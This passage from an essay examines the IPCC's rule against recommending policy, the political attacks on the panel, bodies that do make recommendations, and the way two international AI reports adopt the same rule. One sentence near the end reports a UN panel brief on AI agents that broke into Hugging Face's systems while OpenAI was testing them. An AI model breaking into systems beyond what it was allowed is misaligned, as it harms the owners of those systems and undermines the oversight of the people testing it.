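In November 2009 hackers released emails from the University of East Anglia between climate scientists, many of them IPCC contributors. Critics took the emails as proof that scientists had manipulated data. Soon afterwards, the IPCC's 2007 assessment was found to contain a false claim that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035. According to De Pryck, the date was a typo for 2350 in a document the assessment cited.

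The IPCC handled the glacier error badly. More than a month after the press had publicised it, the panel's official statement still did not say whether there had been a mistake. Pachauri had called an Indian government report that disputed the glacier claim "voodoo science", and later apologised. The InterAcademy Council, whose 2010 review led to the panel's rules on public statements, noted that polls in the United States and Britain showed falling confidence in climate science, and that many scientists considered the main findings unaffected.

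Unlike the disputes above, Pachauri's own statements concerned recommendations. In September 2008 he told the *Observer* that people should give up meat one day a week and then cut down further. The *Taipei Times* (2008) described his comments as the most controversial advice "yet provided by the panel" on what individuals could do, although the panel had provided no such advice. He later called for higher taxes on flying and driving and proposed electricity meters in hotel rooms, so that guests would pay extra for air conditioning.

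By 2010 Pachauri accepted that he had been wrong to give the impression of advocating specific measures. "I will try to clarify that I'm not prescribing anything as a solution," he said, according to the Deccan Herald. He refused to resign. Critics had also asked whether his advisory work for energy companies was a conflict of interest. The accounting firm KPMG found no evidence that he had profited personally, and the review did not investigate the allegation.

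The InterAcademy Council listed complaints about leaders exceeding the panel's mandate among the reasons communications had become "a critical issue". It also warned, "Straying into advocacy can only hurt IPCC's credibility," but offered no measurement to support this. The polls it cited were taken after the emails and the glacier error, so they cannot show how much Pachauri's views on meat hurt the panel. In the experiments with Dr Wilson's Facebook posts, most kinds of advocacy did little or no harm to a scientist's credibility. But a chair is far more prominent than a fictional scientist, and the *Taipei Times* report shows how easily his opinions are attributed to the panel.

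The review also recorded critics' complaint that Working Group II had emphasised the harmful effects of climate change in its 2007 summary. This complaint is about balance, and leaving out policy recommendations does not answer it.

### An energy tax that nobody had proposed

On 19 February 2011 the US House of Representatives voted 244 to 179 to bar federal money for the IPCC. The American Institute of Physics (AIP 2011) called the vote "nearly party-line" and reported that nine Democrats voted in favour and three Republicans against. Solomon (2011), in *US House votes to defund IPCC in Climategate fallout*, put the cut at $13 million.

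Blaine Luetkemeyer, the Missouri Republican who sponsored the amendment, relied on the hacked emails. He told the House that the panel produced "corrupt findings that can be used as justification" for "a massive new energy tax", in a speech quoted in beSpacific's *House Passes Luetkemeyer Amendment to Halt Taxpayer Financing of UN Climate Panel* (2011). The St. Louis Beacon's *Storm of controversy follows Luetkemeyer's climate-change measure* (2011) reports that he meant cap-and-trade, in which companies buy and sell a limited number of emission permits.

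Luetkemeyer's objection is an example of solution aversion in a legislature. He claimed that other people could use the IPCC's findings to justify a tax, which no careful wording could have prevented. He did not claim that the IPCC had recommended one.

The amendment was part of a spending bill that the Senate rejected on 9 March by 56 votes to 44, according to LegiList, so it had no legal effect. But a majority of the House had gone on record against the panel.

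### From refusing to "welcome" to leaving

At the climate conference in Katowice in December 2018, the United States, Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Russia refused to "welcome" the IPCC's 1.5°C report and offered to "note" it instead. Governments had asked for the report when they adopted the Paris Agreement. It found that carbon dioxide emissions fall by about 45 percent between 2010 and 2030 in pathways that keep warming to 1.5°C with little or no overshoot.

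The United States said that welcoming the report would imply endorsing it. A conditional finding was awkward enough for the four governments that they did not need to accuse the panel of recommending anything. A government that has accepted the Paris goals and also welcomes a report on what they require will find it harder to defend a plan that falls short. The conference eventually welcomed only the report's "timely completion" and invited countries to use it. The four governments had kept the conference from formally welcoming the report itself, but its findings still dominated the discussion.

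In July 2025 the US Department of Energy published a rival assessment. Energy Secretary Chris Wright chose its five authors, all known for doubting mainstream views of climate risk. They argued that carbon dioxide does less economic damage than most people believe and that aggressive emissions cuts could do more harm than good. The report was mainly an attack on the IPCC's findings. But the Environmental Protection Agency cited it the same month in proposing to withdraw its own 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger the public, which was the legal basis for regulating them.

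One of the five was John Christy, whom Randol had recommended to the White House in 2001. The papers attached to that memo include Christy's Senate testimony from the year before. He said that climate models predicted the atmosphere several kilometres up would warm faster than the surface, but satellites had found it warming less than a third as fast. This was a legitimate scientific objection that researchers could test. In 2005 other researchers found an error in how Christy and his colleague Roy Spencer, another of the five authors in 2025, had corrected for the satellites' drifting orbits. Fixing the error raised the measured warming trend and removed much of the discrepancy, though not all of it in the tropics.

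More than 85 scientists published a long rebuttal of the Energy Department's rival assessment. The department disbanded the group that wrote the assessment in September 2025, after environmental organisations sued. In January 2026 a federal judge ruled that the department had broken the law on advisory committees. The EPA withdrew its 2009 finding in February anyway, relying on its reading of the law. The assessment seems to have been less useful than the government had hoped.

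On 7 January 2026 President Donald Trump ordered the United States to leave 66 international organisations, including the IPCC and the climate convention. The White House accused many of the 66 of promoting radical climate policies, among other things, but gave no separate reason for leaving the IPCC. The accusation is wrong about the panel's reports themselves, but it repeats Luetkemeyer's argument if it refers to what other people do with them.

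The withdrawal is the most serious of these attacks, since the United States helped design the panel and has supplied many of its authors. American scientists can still take part if observer organisations nominate them. By withdrawing, the government gives up the power its delegates had used for decades to block sentences in the summaries. An IPCC speech in Bangkok that March described the panel as holding together "despite testing times" (IPCC, 2026).

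### How often prescription was the charge

| Date | Attackers | Charge | Result | Target |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1995 | Developing countries, environmental groups | Economists valued poor people's lives too low | Chapter stayed, but the summary distanced itself from it | Finding |
| 1996 | Global Climate Coalition, Seitz, Singer | Authors altered a chapter after governments had accepted it | More formal review rules; US support for binding targets went ahead | Procedure; feared carbon taxes |
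| 2001–2002 | ExxonMobil, other energy lobbyists, US government | Watson was biased and had a personal agenda | Governments elected Pachauri, 76 to 49 | Person, partly for public statements |
| 2009–2010 | Critics of climate science, press, some supporters of the panel | Manipulated data, a false glacier date, a chair who advocated policies | Lower public confidence, outside review, new rules | Findings, procedure, person, the chair's recommendations |
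| 2011 | US House of Representatives | "Corrupt findings" could justify an energy tax | Passed the House, 244 to 179; failed in the Senate | Inferred policy, findings |
| 2018 | US, Saudi Arabia, Kuwait, Russia | To welcome the report would be to endorse it (US) | Conference welcomed only its "timely completion" | Findings and what they implied for policy |
| 2025 | US Department of Energy | Mainstream science overstates the danger | EPA cited the rival report in a proposal; court ruled against the department | Findings; feared regulation |
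| 2026 | US president | Many international bodies promote radical climate policies | US left the IPCC | Inferred policy, described as advocacy |

In none of the eight cases was the main charge that an IPCC report prescribed policy. That was a minor charge in 1996, when the Global Climate Coalition objected to a few words in Chapter 8. It was a bigger part of the complaints about Watson and Pachauri, but those were about what the chairs said in public. The White House statement of 2026 is a fourth case that included the charge, if an accusation against dozens of organisations at once counts as one against the IPCC.

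The cases involving the chairs suggest that a panel should be careful about what its leaders say. They are not evidence about what would happen if a report recommended a carbon tax, because no report has recommended one.

Delegates in Berlin often complained that a sentence was prescriptive, but the panel's outside opponents hardly used the word. Delegates have all agreed to the rule against prescription, so invoking it may get a sentence changed. Newspaper readers have probably never heard of the rule and will be more alarmed by a claim that somebody tampered with the evidence.

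Outsiders accused the IPCC of bias. In 1996 the Global Climate Coalition used the panel's promise of neutrality against it, quoting its commitment to objective and balanced reports and arguing that scientific reports should "tell both sides of the story".

These eight cases are a small, non-random sample of famous attacks, and American politics dominates all but the first. A list of every hostile editorial or parliamentary speech since 1995 might well contain more complaints about prescription.

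### Attacks that never happened

Defenders of the rule have a strong argument that these attacks don't show it is useless. The attackers may have concentrated on procedures, people and inferred policies because the IPCC had made no policy recommendations for them to attack. Had it recommended a carbon tax, Seitz would not have needed to compare two versions of Chapter 8, and Luetkemeyer could have quoted the recommendation.

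The IPCC can answer some charges better than others. An accusation that it broke its rules can be false or exaggerated, and other people can investigate it. In 1996 the panel's defenders could point out that no government at the Madrid meeting had backed that charge. If the panel had recommended a carbon tax, an accusation of doing so would have been true, and governments that opposed the tax might have felt obliged to support the accusation. Pearce and Mahony suggest that keeping out of questions about values may increase an assessment's scientific authority but make it somewhat less relevant. If so, the panel may have had more authority when it was attacked.

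This reply could well be right, but the record cannot confirm it. If the rule works, accusations of prescription should be rare because the panel makes few recommendations. They should also be rare if opponents care only about the policies they expect to follow from the findings, since those opponents will attack the findings whatever else the report contains. The table also cannot include any attacks that the rule deterred.

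Comparing different periods in the IPCC's history does little to show how many more attacks there would have been without the neutrality rule, because the rule has hardly changed since the 1990s. Political events help to explain when the attacks came. Seitz wrote a month before a climate conference at which the United States was expected to change its policy. Randol sent his memo when a new president took office, and Luetkemeyer won his vote weeks after Republicans took control of the House.

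Two comparisons count slightly against the rule's defenders. The United States helped to replace Watson with Pachauri, who immediately called for larger emissions cuts. This suggests that the United States was not mainly concerned about a chair's advocacy. After 2011 the panel had stricter rules on what its leaders could say, yet the most serious attack came in 2026. But the United States may have misjudged Pachauri, and a government hostile to climate policy might have left any climate panel, however discreet its chair.

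For thirty years the IPCC declined to recommend a carbon tax, but this neutrality did not stop its opponents from attacking it over one. Its record can't show whether they would have done more damage if it had recommended the tax. The best place to look for an answer is among scientific bodies that do make recommendations.

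## What neutrality may have preserved, compared with bodies that recommend

The neutrality rule may have helped the IPCC with governments even if it did little to placate lobbyists or American congressmen. Governments commission the panel's reports, approve the summaries and decide how to use them, so their cooperation matters more than the goodwill of critics. Defenders of the rule can point out that states with opposed interests stayed in the panel for decades, treaty negotiators kept using its reports, and judges came to rely on them.

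The IPCC avoids recommendations and also has governments approve its summaries, and either practice could explain its standing. Separating their effects requires comparing the IPCC with bodies that do make recommendations.

### Why opposed governments stayed

The IPCC still had 195 members in July 2025, including oil exporters and islands threatened by rising seas. They fought over sentences but kept approving summaries. Even the governments that make approvals difficult seem to want a say. When the provisional agenda for a 2026 session left out the dispute over the next reports' timetable, Saudi Arabia insisted on adding it, and countries including China, India, Kenya and Russia objected to the omission, according to Carbon Brief's *IPCC frustrating and disappointing meeting leaves AR7 timeline in deadlock*.

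Continued membership is only weak evidence that a government respects the panel. Any UN member state can join, and each member can block text, so a government that dislikes climate policy has more reason to stay than to leave. On this view, governments stayed because they had a say in approving the text. Tony Oweke negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries. He takes a similar view of legitimacy in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, writing that governments grant it to institutions that respond to their priorities and represent their different circumstances. Legitimacy of this kind depends more on taking part in the process than on how the text is worded.

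Governments also seem to want neutrality, because they keep writing it into the rules of new panels. Geneva Environment Network's *Operating Principles* (2023) compares several sets of rules. When governments set up a biodiversity panel in 2012, they told it to provide "policy-relevant information, but not policy-prescriptive advice". They used nearly the same words when they called for a panel on chemicals and waste. If they needed only a veto over the summary, they would have had little reason to add the clause.

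The most likely explanation is that neutrality makes reports easier for governments to approve. The United States could approve the 1.5°C summary in 2018 without endorsing all of its findings, but it could hardly have approved one that recommended that it close its coal plants. The IPCC's Principles also make it easier to dissent. When there is no consensus, differing views on the science go in the report and differing views on policy go in the record of the session, so a government can object to a policy without disputing the science.

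If this is right, a report gets its standing with governments from their approval, and they approve it partly because it is neutral. A body that asks governments to approve recommendations should then have more trouble getting approval than the IPCC does.

### What negotiators took from the reports

Agrawala argued in 1998 that neither the 1992 climate convention nor the Kyoto Protocol would have been possible without the IPCC. But Lidskog and Sundqvist, in their chapter in De Pryck and Hulme, reject the simple account in which each assessment produced the next treaty, because many things other than knowledge affect climate policy. It is much easier to show that negotiators used the reports than to show that the reports changed the outcome.

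The agreement reached in Cancún in December 2010 is a good example of how the IPCC and governments are supposed to divide the work. Citing the IPCC's 2007 assessment, governments agreed that "deep cuts in global greenhouse gas emissions are required according to science" and said the cuts were meant to hold warming below 2°C. The panel had supplied the causal claim, and governments added the goal and the statement that they "should take urgent action".

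Negotiators cited the assessment as the authority for their temperature goal even though it contained the glacier error and the InterAcademy Council's review had come out only four months earlier. An assessment can evidently keep its standing with governments in a year when its public reputation suffers.

An older example counts against neutrality. The IPCC's first assessment, in 1990, made the contentious recommendation that industrialized countries "should take the lead" on climate change because they produced most of the emissions. In its 2025 opinion, the International Court of Justice found that this and related findings were later "reflected to a large extent" in the climate convention. So one of the panel's clearest contributions to a treaty came when it still prescribed policy.

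Governments' approval explains the 1990 case better than neutrality does. Government officials dominated the working group on responses, so the sentence about industrialized countries was already close to a negotiated position. It probably reached the treaty easily because many of the same governments had agreed to it. A panel of independent scientists might have had much less success with the same sentence.

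### What the judges relied on

In March 2023 the General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, what international law requires states to do about climate change. The court answered on 23 July 2025 with an advisory opinion, which does not bind states but carries considerable legal weight. The judges adopted it unanimously, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 23 July 2025* (2025). Carbon Brief's *ICJ* reports that before the hearings they had taken the unusual step of meeting privately with IPCC chair Jim Skea and eight other climate scientists.

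The court relied "primarily" on IPCC reports because, it said, the participants agreed that these were the best available science. Kuwait, Russia and the United States, which had all refused to "welcome" the 1.5°C report in 2018, spoke at the hearings. The American lawyers represented the Biden administration, so their position is weak evidence of the views of the government that took office a month later. Still, it is remarkable that states on opposite sides of a case about their own liability accepted the same account of the facts.

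The judges then used the law to decide what states ought to do. States have a duty to act with due diligence to prevent significant harm to the environment, and the standard becomes stricter as the risk grows and the science becomes clearer. Once the court had accepted the IPCC's findings on risk, it could call the standard "stringent" without any recommendation from the panel. IGSD's *Three Highest Courts, One Message* (2026) describes the same reliance on the IPCC in three advisory opinions, including one from the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea. In all three, the courts treat deep and rapid emissions cuts as necessary to avoid the worst effects of climate change.

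Line-by-line approval can't be the whole reason for the court's trust, because the judges also used passages that had never gone through it. They quoted Working Group III's figures for carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels and industry since 1850, which show that developed countries produced 57 percent, three developing regions together 28 percent, and the least developed countries 0.4 percent. These figures come from a chapter of the 2022 report, not its summary. In Berlin, governments had deleted this kind of comparison between groups of countries. The statement that warming of 1.5°C "is not considered 'safe'" for most nations also comes from a chapter and is a value judgement as well as a finding.

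There is little sign that neutrality persuaded the court either. In describing the IPCC, the judges mentioned review by experts and governments, stated levels of confidence and the line-by-line approval of summaries, but not the neutrality rule. They repeated the 1990 recommendation about industrialized countries without treating it as a flaw. They also cited the World Health Organization, which routinely makes recommendations, as having acknowledged the effects of climate change.

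Silence in a judgment isn't proof. If the IPCC had spent thirty years calling for carbon taxes, a lawyer for an oil exporter might have challenged its impartiality, and the participants might not have agreed about its reports. The court also didn't need the panel's most value-laden work. Foster points out in *Science and the Precautionary Principle* that the judges did not examine the pathways to 1.5°C, such as those with and without carbon removal. They relied mainly on findings about causes and harm, which are easier to keep neutral than findings about what to do. Expert review and the breadth of scientific agreement may have mattered more to them than neutrality or approval.

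### Bodies that recommend

Britain and the European Union both have scientific advisers whose job includes recommending climate targets. The UN's Global Environment Outlook is closer to the IPCC, because governments are supposed to approve its summary, but its latest edition gave much more direct advice.

| Body | Gives direct advice on policy | Governments approve its summary |
| --- | --- | --- |
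| IPCC | No | Yes |
| UK Climate Change Committee | Yes, as a legal duty | No |
| EU scientific advisory board | Yes | No |
| Global Environment Outlook, seventh edition | Yes | They tried and failed |

The British and European bodies can show whether scientists who recommend a target lose the trust of the governments they advise. The Global Environment Outlook is a better test of whether neutrality makes approval possible.

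### Britain's carbon budgets

Parliament created the Climate Change Committee in the Climate Change Act 2008. The committee recommends a limit on the UK's emissions for each five-year period, and ministers then propose a limit to Parliament. These limits are also called carbon budgets, but unlike the IPCC's budgets, they are legal caps on one country's greenhouse gas emissions. Ministers may propose a different limit from the one the committee recommends, but they must publish their reasons.

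Governments adopted the recommended level for each of the first six budgets, which run to 2037. Labour set the first three, a coalition of Conservatives and Liberal Democrats the fourth, and Conservative governments the fifth and sixth. In 2019 a Conservative government also accepted the committee's advice to aim for net zero by 2050 and put it into law within two months. If recommending a target automatically made scientists look partisan, a new governing party should have rejected their advice much earlier.

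Six out of six slightly overstates the committee's influence. Ministers accepted the fourth budget in 2011 but insisted on reviewing it in 2014, when they left it unchanged. For years they also kept international aviation and shipping out of the budgets, against the committee's wishes. Accepting a limit for a period more than ten years away is also easier than taking immediate action, such as insulating houses. The committee has repeatedly reported that governments lacked the policies to meet the limits they had set.

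The agreement between the parties then broke down. In October 2025 the Conservative leader, Kemi Badenoch, promised to repeal the Climate Change Act if her party returned to power. Repeal would remove the carbon budgets and the committee's legal basis. Theresa May, the Conservative prime minister who had put net zero into law, called the pledge a catastrophic mistake.

Badenoch said that climate change was real but objected to the Act's cost and to how it constrained ministers. In the United States, opponents of a carbon tax attacked the findings of a panel that had never proposed one. A body that openly recommends policy may give its opponents something to attack other than the evidence, which would be an argument against the neutrality rule. One politician's speech is not enough to establish that, though. Defenders of neutrality could also cite Badenoch's opposition to the Act as proof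 of their view, since an adviser whose recommendations become law can lose its position when a party turns against the law.

Britain also differed from the United States before the committee existed. The 2008 Act passed with hardly any votes against it, so we can't credit the committee with the cross-party agreement that helped to create it. A country whose parties were already fighting over climate science would probably never have set up such a body, or would have abolished it after the next election.

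### Europe's target for 2040

The European Scientific Advisory Board on Climate Change has 15 members and gets its role from the EU's 2021 climate law. In June 2023 it recommended that the EU cut its net emissions by 90 to 95 percent from 1990 levels by 2040. The board had considered both what was feasible and what Europe's fair contribution would be, so it openly made the kind of value judgement that the IPCC leaves to others.

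Negotiators for the EU's governments and Parliament agreed in December 2025 on a target of cutting emissions by 90 percent from 1990 levels by 2040. That is within the board's recommended range, but up to five percentage points may come from credits for emissions cuts in other countries. The board had advised against this because it wanted the EU to make the whole cut at home. If the EU uses all the credits, its own emissions need to fall by only 85 percent. For every 100 tonnes it emitted in 1990, it could still emit 15 in 2040, compared with 10 at the bottom of the board's range.

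So politicians followed the headline number but weakened what it meant. The board's range still gave the negotiations a reference point against which anyone could measure the final deal. The IPCC gave readers no such reference point when it approved a sentence on the Kyoto Protocol that mentions "lessons" the Protocol offers without naming any. The governments that found 90 percent too expensive argued mainly about costs to industry and the use of credits, which they could do without rejecting climate science.

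### A summary that governments did not approve

The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) has published its *Global Environment Outlook* roughly every five years since 1997. In late October 2025, governments met in Nairobi for five days to approve the summary of the seventh edition line by line, but they could not agree on it. UNEP confirmed that this had never happened before, according to AFP's *Fight over fossil fuels nixes key text of UN environment report* (2025). AFP, which had seen the minutes, reported that Saudi Arabia and the United States opposed references to phasing out fossil fuels, and that other countries objected to language on gender, conflict and environmentally harmful subsidies.

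UNEP's *Global Environment Outlook 7* (2025) makes recommendations fairly freely. The UN Environment Assembly resolution that requested it does not forbid prescription and calls for an evaluation of how well global policy is working. The report carries an executive summary by its authors in place of an approved one. In it, they write that governments and others "need to" provide the necessary finance and deploy suitable technologies, and they call for "phasing out and repurposing" about $1.5 trillion a year of harmful subsidies. A disclaimer attributes these views to the authors.

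Robert Watson, whom the United States had helped to remove as chair of the IPCC in 2002, was one of the report's four co-chairs. He was still outspoken, telling reporters at the launch on 9 December, "We clearly have to eliminate the use of fossil fuels over the coming decades."

Within days of the failure, several delegations at the Environment Assembly objected to mentioning the report in a decision because governments had not approved its summary, and delegates removed the reference, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 1–12 December 2025* (2025). Ministers did welcome the report's launch in their declaration, and Switzerland spoke for 58 states in defence of scientific panels. But the removal is the most direct evidence that approval matters in negotiations, because opponents could keep the report out of a decision by pointing to the missing approval, without disputing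 any of its findings.

Henri Rueff, one of the report's coordinating lead authors, drew a similar conclusion in an interview with Allheilig, *We need stronger international cooperation, not less*. He said that findings without government endorsement lose the political legitimacy needed for collective action, and that a few delegations can use consensus rules to block a text on procedural grounds. As an author, he had a stake in the outcome, but the deleted reference supports his view.

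It is less clear whether a neutrality rule would have saved the summary. In 2018 governments approved an IPCC summary stating that limiting warming to 1.5°C would require rapid and far-reaching transitions in energy and other systems. Saudi Arabia and the United States took part in the approval. That statement has consequences for fossil fuels too, but it lets readers decide whether to pursue the 1.5°C goal. The comparison suggests that this conditional form helps governments agree.

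Governments approved a summary for every earlier edition of the *Global Environment Outlook*, which makes the explanation less certain. Rueff says that those editions mainly documented environmental problems, while the seventh concentrated on solutions. The move towards advice may have caused the failure. But politics had also changed. Countries had just failed to agree on a plastics treaty, and the United States then dissociated itself from every resolution and decision of the December assembly. A month later it left the IPCC, which does not make recommendations. Under a consensus rule, one determined government can block approval, and more careful wording would probably not have won over the United States. Nor would it have settled the other countries' objections to language on gender and conflict.

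### Different bodies, different jobs

These bodies all differ from the IPCC in more than whether they make recommendations. The British committee advises a single government under a law that Parliament passed almost unanimously. The EU board advises institutions that had already committed to climate neutrality by 2050. The IPCC has to work with 195 governments that agree on far less, and they may be unable to approve a recommendation that would be useful to a government with a target.

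Success also means different things in each case. The British committee succeeds when ministers adopt its number, while the IPCC succeeds when governments approve and use its findings, so there is no common scale for comparing six adopted budgets with seven failed or successful summaries. The British committee also began work in a time of unusual agreement, whereas the seventh *Global Environment Outlook* came out when several environmental negotiations were failing at once.

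The InterAcademy Council said that advocacy can only hurt the IPCC's credibility, and people often say the same of scientific advice in general. The British record is hard to reconcile with the general claim, because for well over a decade governments of different parties followed a committee's recommendations for specific targets. It shows that scientists can make recommendations without losing influence, but not that the IPCC could.

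The case for neutrality is strongest when a report needs the consent of governments that want opposite things. In that case, leaving out recommendations probably makes approval easier, and approval makes the report harder to ignore in later negotiations. An assessment that needs no government approval benefits less from neutrality, because its authors can publish a sentence about fossil fuels without Saudi Arabia's consent.

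## How the two international AI reports apply the rule

Two international assessments of AI have adopted the IPCC's rule against recommending policy, but neither has a session like the IPCC's, where governments approve the text and enforce the rule. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report, which began as a British initiative. He also co-chairs the UN AI Panel, formally the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 members the General Assembly appointed.

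### A report commissioned at Bletchley

Britain held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The countries there agreed to support an "international, independent and inclusive" report on the most advanced AI, according to the UK government's *'State of the Science' Report* (2023), a statement by the summit's chair. Britain commissioned Bengio, a Turing Award winner, to lead it. The mandate already included the rule that the report "will not make policy or regulatory recommendations", according to the text on the website of Mila, the Quebec AI institute Bengio founded.

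The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), a rulebook issued in February 2024, states that reports "will be neutral on policy issues and will not make policy recommendations". This is stricter than the IPCC's Principles, which use the weaker "should" in requiring neutrality and never mention prescription.

Later statements of the rule are a little looser. Bengio wrote of the 2024 interim report, in *The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, that "as requested, it does not make policy recommendations". The UK government described the first full edition, of January 2025, in almost the same words. In the second edition, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write that the report "does not make specific policy recommendations". The added "specific" would allow general ones, such as a call for governments to take AI risks more seriously,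 though it may just be careless wording. They also write that the report does not endorse "any particular policy or regulatory approach", which comes close to a promise of neutrality.

Under the 2024 rulebook, Bengio, as chair, chose the writers and had the final say over the scope and wording. Governments nominated representatives to an Expert Advisory Panel, which commented on drafts. If its members could not agree, Bengio decided, and anyone who still objected could have the objection noted in a footnote or appendix.

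That rulebook covered only the first report. For the 2026 edition, Bengio and his colleagues state that the writing team "jointly had full discretion" over the content and that the governments' nominees gave only technical feedback. Outside specialists commented on early drafts. The nominees then reviewed a full draft, as did senior researchers, companies and civil society organisations. The companies included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, whose products the report assesses.

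The team also narrowed the subject in 2026 to "emerging risks", those arising from the most capable systems. The 2025 edition had also covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects. One sensible reason for the change was to avoid duplicating the UN AI Panel's work. But a reader who worries more about copyright than about losing control of AI could fairly object that the new scope favours other people's priorities. At the IPCC, governments would have had to approve such a change in the outline.

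### A panel created by the General Assembly

The UN AI Panel's rule comes from resolution 79/325, which governments adopted by consensus on 26 August 2025. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) asks the panel for "one annual policy-relevant but non-prescriptive summary report", plus thematic briefs when the panel sees a need. The United Nations (2025) had used the same phrase in a draft that June, and it was unchanged after the last two months of negotiation. It was probably not very controversial. United Nations University (2025) says that the UN most often seeks scientific consensus through bodies that gather scientific evidence for policymakers, and that these bodies do not prescribe policy.

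The resolution forbids prescription but does not require neutrality or contain the word "neutral". The IPCC's Principles require neutrality without forbidding prescription, so the panel has the easier rule to follow.

In its preliminary report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) uses the IPCC's formula, "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive", and claims a "strictly scientific, non-political mandate". It also promises a balanced analysis, which it defines as evaluating data "without undue bias towards optimism or pessimism". This definition concerns balance about the technology, so a panel could meet it and still favour binding laws over voluntary commitments, or the reverse.

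More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied to join the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, according to its *FAQ*. The UN Secretary-General recommended 40 of them, and the General Assembly appointed them in February 2026. The resolution allows at most two members from any one country or employer, bars UN staff and requires members to disclose conflicts of interest. At their first meeting, on 3 March, the members elected Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner, as co-chairs.

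The preliminary report came out on 1 July, five days before the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly UN meeting that the same resolution created. According to the *Preliminary Report* page of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, the next annual report is due in time for the second Dialogue, in New York in May 2027. In between, on 21 September, the panel released its first thematic brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*. It concerned AI agents that, while OpenAI was testing them, had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The brief's web page restates the rule: "Rather than issuing recommendations", the brief reviews practices from fields such as aviation and nuclear power as options for decision-makers.

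The Dialogue gives governments a separate place to argue about policy. In 2027 its co-chairs will try to get them to agree on "common understandings" about priorities for governing AI. So governments separated the scientists from the diplomats at the start, rather than two years later as they did with the IPCC.

The resolution also confines the panel to "the non-military domain", so the preliminary report leaves out autonomous weapons and malicious uses of chemical and biological technology that concern the military. The panel can assess how an AI system might help a criminal make a biological weapon, but not how it might help an army make one. Anyone who reads the report as a complete account of AI's dangers will underestimate them. The omission is similar to that of the sea-wall report that left out the floods, but here governments wrote it into the mandate and the panel openly declares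 it.

The two AI bodies overlap. Bengio is involved in both, and the researchers Bernhard Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir sit on the UN AI Panel and were senior advisers to the 2026 Safety Report. The panel also cites the Safety Report when it describes the "evidence dilemma", the choice between acting before the evidence is firm and waiting until it may be too late. Agreement between the two reports is therefore weaker confirmation than agreement between two unconnected groups would be.

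### The rule without the approval session

| | IPCC | International AI Safety Report | UN AI Panel |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who appoints the authors | Working group bureaus, mostly from governments' nominees | The chair, whom Britain commissioned | General Assembly, from the Secretary-General's list |
| Who sets the questions | Governments approve the outline | Chair and writing team, within the summit's mandate | The panel, within the resolution |
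| Do governments approve the text? | Yes, the summary line by line | No, but their nominees comment on drafts | No |
| How disagreement is recorded | Scientific views in the report, policy views in the record of the session | Footnotes or an appendix, under the 2024 rules | A general statement of "broad consensus" |
| How often reports appear | Full assessment every six or seven years, special reports in between | About once a year | Once a year, plus thematic briefs |
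| What is excluded | Topics that governments keep out of the outline | Since 2026, bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects | Military uses |

The third row of the table matters most because, without a government veto, only the authors and any reviewers they chose to listen to could keep a recommendation out of a report. Governments agreed to the rule when they set up the two bodies, and since then they have had to trust the authors to follow it.

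The rule is also less useful in these reports, because they do not need it to help win governments' approval. It may have helped the UN AI Panel win votes earlier, because governments that disagree about regulating AI could all support a panel that would not tell them how to do it. The panel still uses the rule to reassure them. In its FAQ, it responds to the question of whether it wants to slow down or regulate AI by saying that it will not "prescribe policy".

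### Faster, and harder to censor

The UN AI Panel wrote its preliminary report in about three months, with one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online meetings. A full IPCC cycle takes six or seven years, which would be far too slow for AI. The preliminary report cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. At that rate, task length would double at least ten times in six years, increasing at least a thousandfold. The thematic brief appeared about two months after the events it describes.

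Skipping government approval explains only part of this speed, since the approval session takes about a week of the IPCC's six- or seven-year cycle. The UN AI Panel also saved time on review. It calls its first report a foundation for "wider consultation with external experts", so much of that consultation had yet to happen, and it released the thematic brief as an "advance unedited version". The Safety Report is a better model, since each edition goes through outside review and a new one still comes out about once a year.

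The gain in independence is clearer. In Berlin, one or two countries could get a sentence about international cooperation removed. Saudi Arabia also has a nominee on the Safety Report's advisory panel, but that nominee can only request changes, which the writers can refuse. The UN AI Panel's findings are "not subject to UN review or approval", according to its FAQ. Its members have promised not to take instructions from any government, and the UN University staff who help with drafting answer to the panel on content.

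Both bodies still depend on governments for money or staff. Germany, Japan and Spain, along with the Omidyar Network Fund, helped to pay for the UN AI Panel's work, and staff of Britain's AI Security Institute make up much of the Safety Report's secretariat. This support gives governments much less influence than a veto over individual sentences would.

### Nobody's signature

Governments formally agree to IPCC summaries, but no government has accepted anything in the AI reports. According to its disclaimer, the 2026 Safety Report does not necessarily represent the views of its chair, writers, advisers or the governments that supported it. Under the UN AI Panel's disclaimer, "no member is expected to endorse every single point". A diplomat who dislikes a finding can therefore dismiss it without contradicting anything their government has agreed to.

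This could matter in negotiations, as it did when delegates removed a reference to the seventh *Global Environment Outlook* from a UN decision. The cases differ somewhat, because governments had tried and failed to approve that report's summary, whereas nobody planned to have them approve the AI reports. An opponent can't claim that governments failed to agree on the AI reports, but can still point out that governments never approved them.

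A report that needs no approval can also be published without an important country taking part. The nominating countries named in the 2026 Safety Report include China and Saudi Arabia but not the United States, which, according to the UN AI Panel, has about 75 percent of the computing power in the world's top 500 AI supercomputers. A consensus rule would have let an unwilling great power block the report or remove its substance. Bengio's team could publish what it liked because there was no such rule, but the US government, which has the most influence over AI companies, has less reason to feel bound by the result.

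Governments also keep some control over the UN AI Panel through its mandate. The General Assembly may decide at a review whether to continue the panel's terms of reference. The review falls during the session that begins in September 2027, a few months after the next annual report. The members' three-year terms run out in 2029. A government that cannot delete a sentence from the May report could try to weaken or close the panel at the review. That would be a clumsy way to remove one unwelcome finding, so individual findings may be fairly well protected. But the prospect of the review could make the authors cautious about the whole report, much as IPCC authors sometimes censor themselves before a plenary.

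### Procedures still to be written

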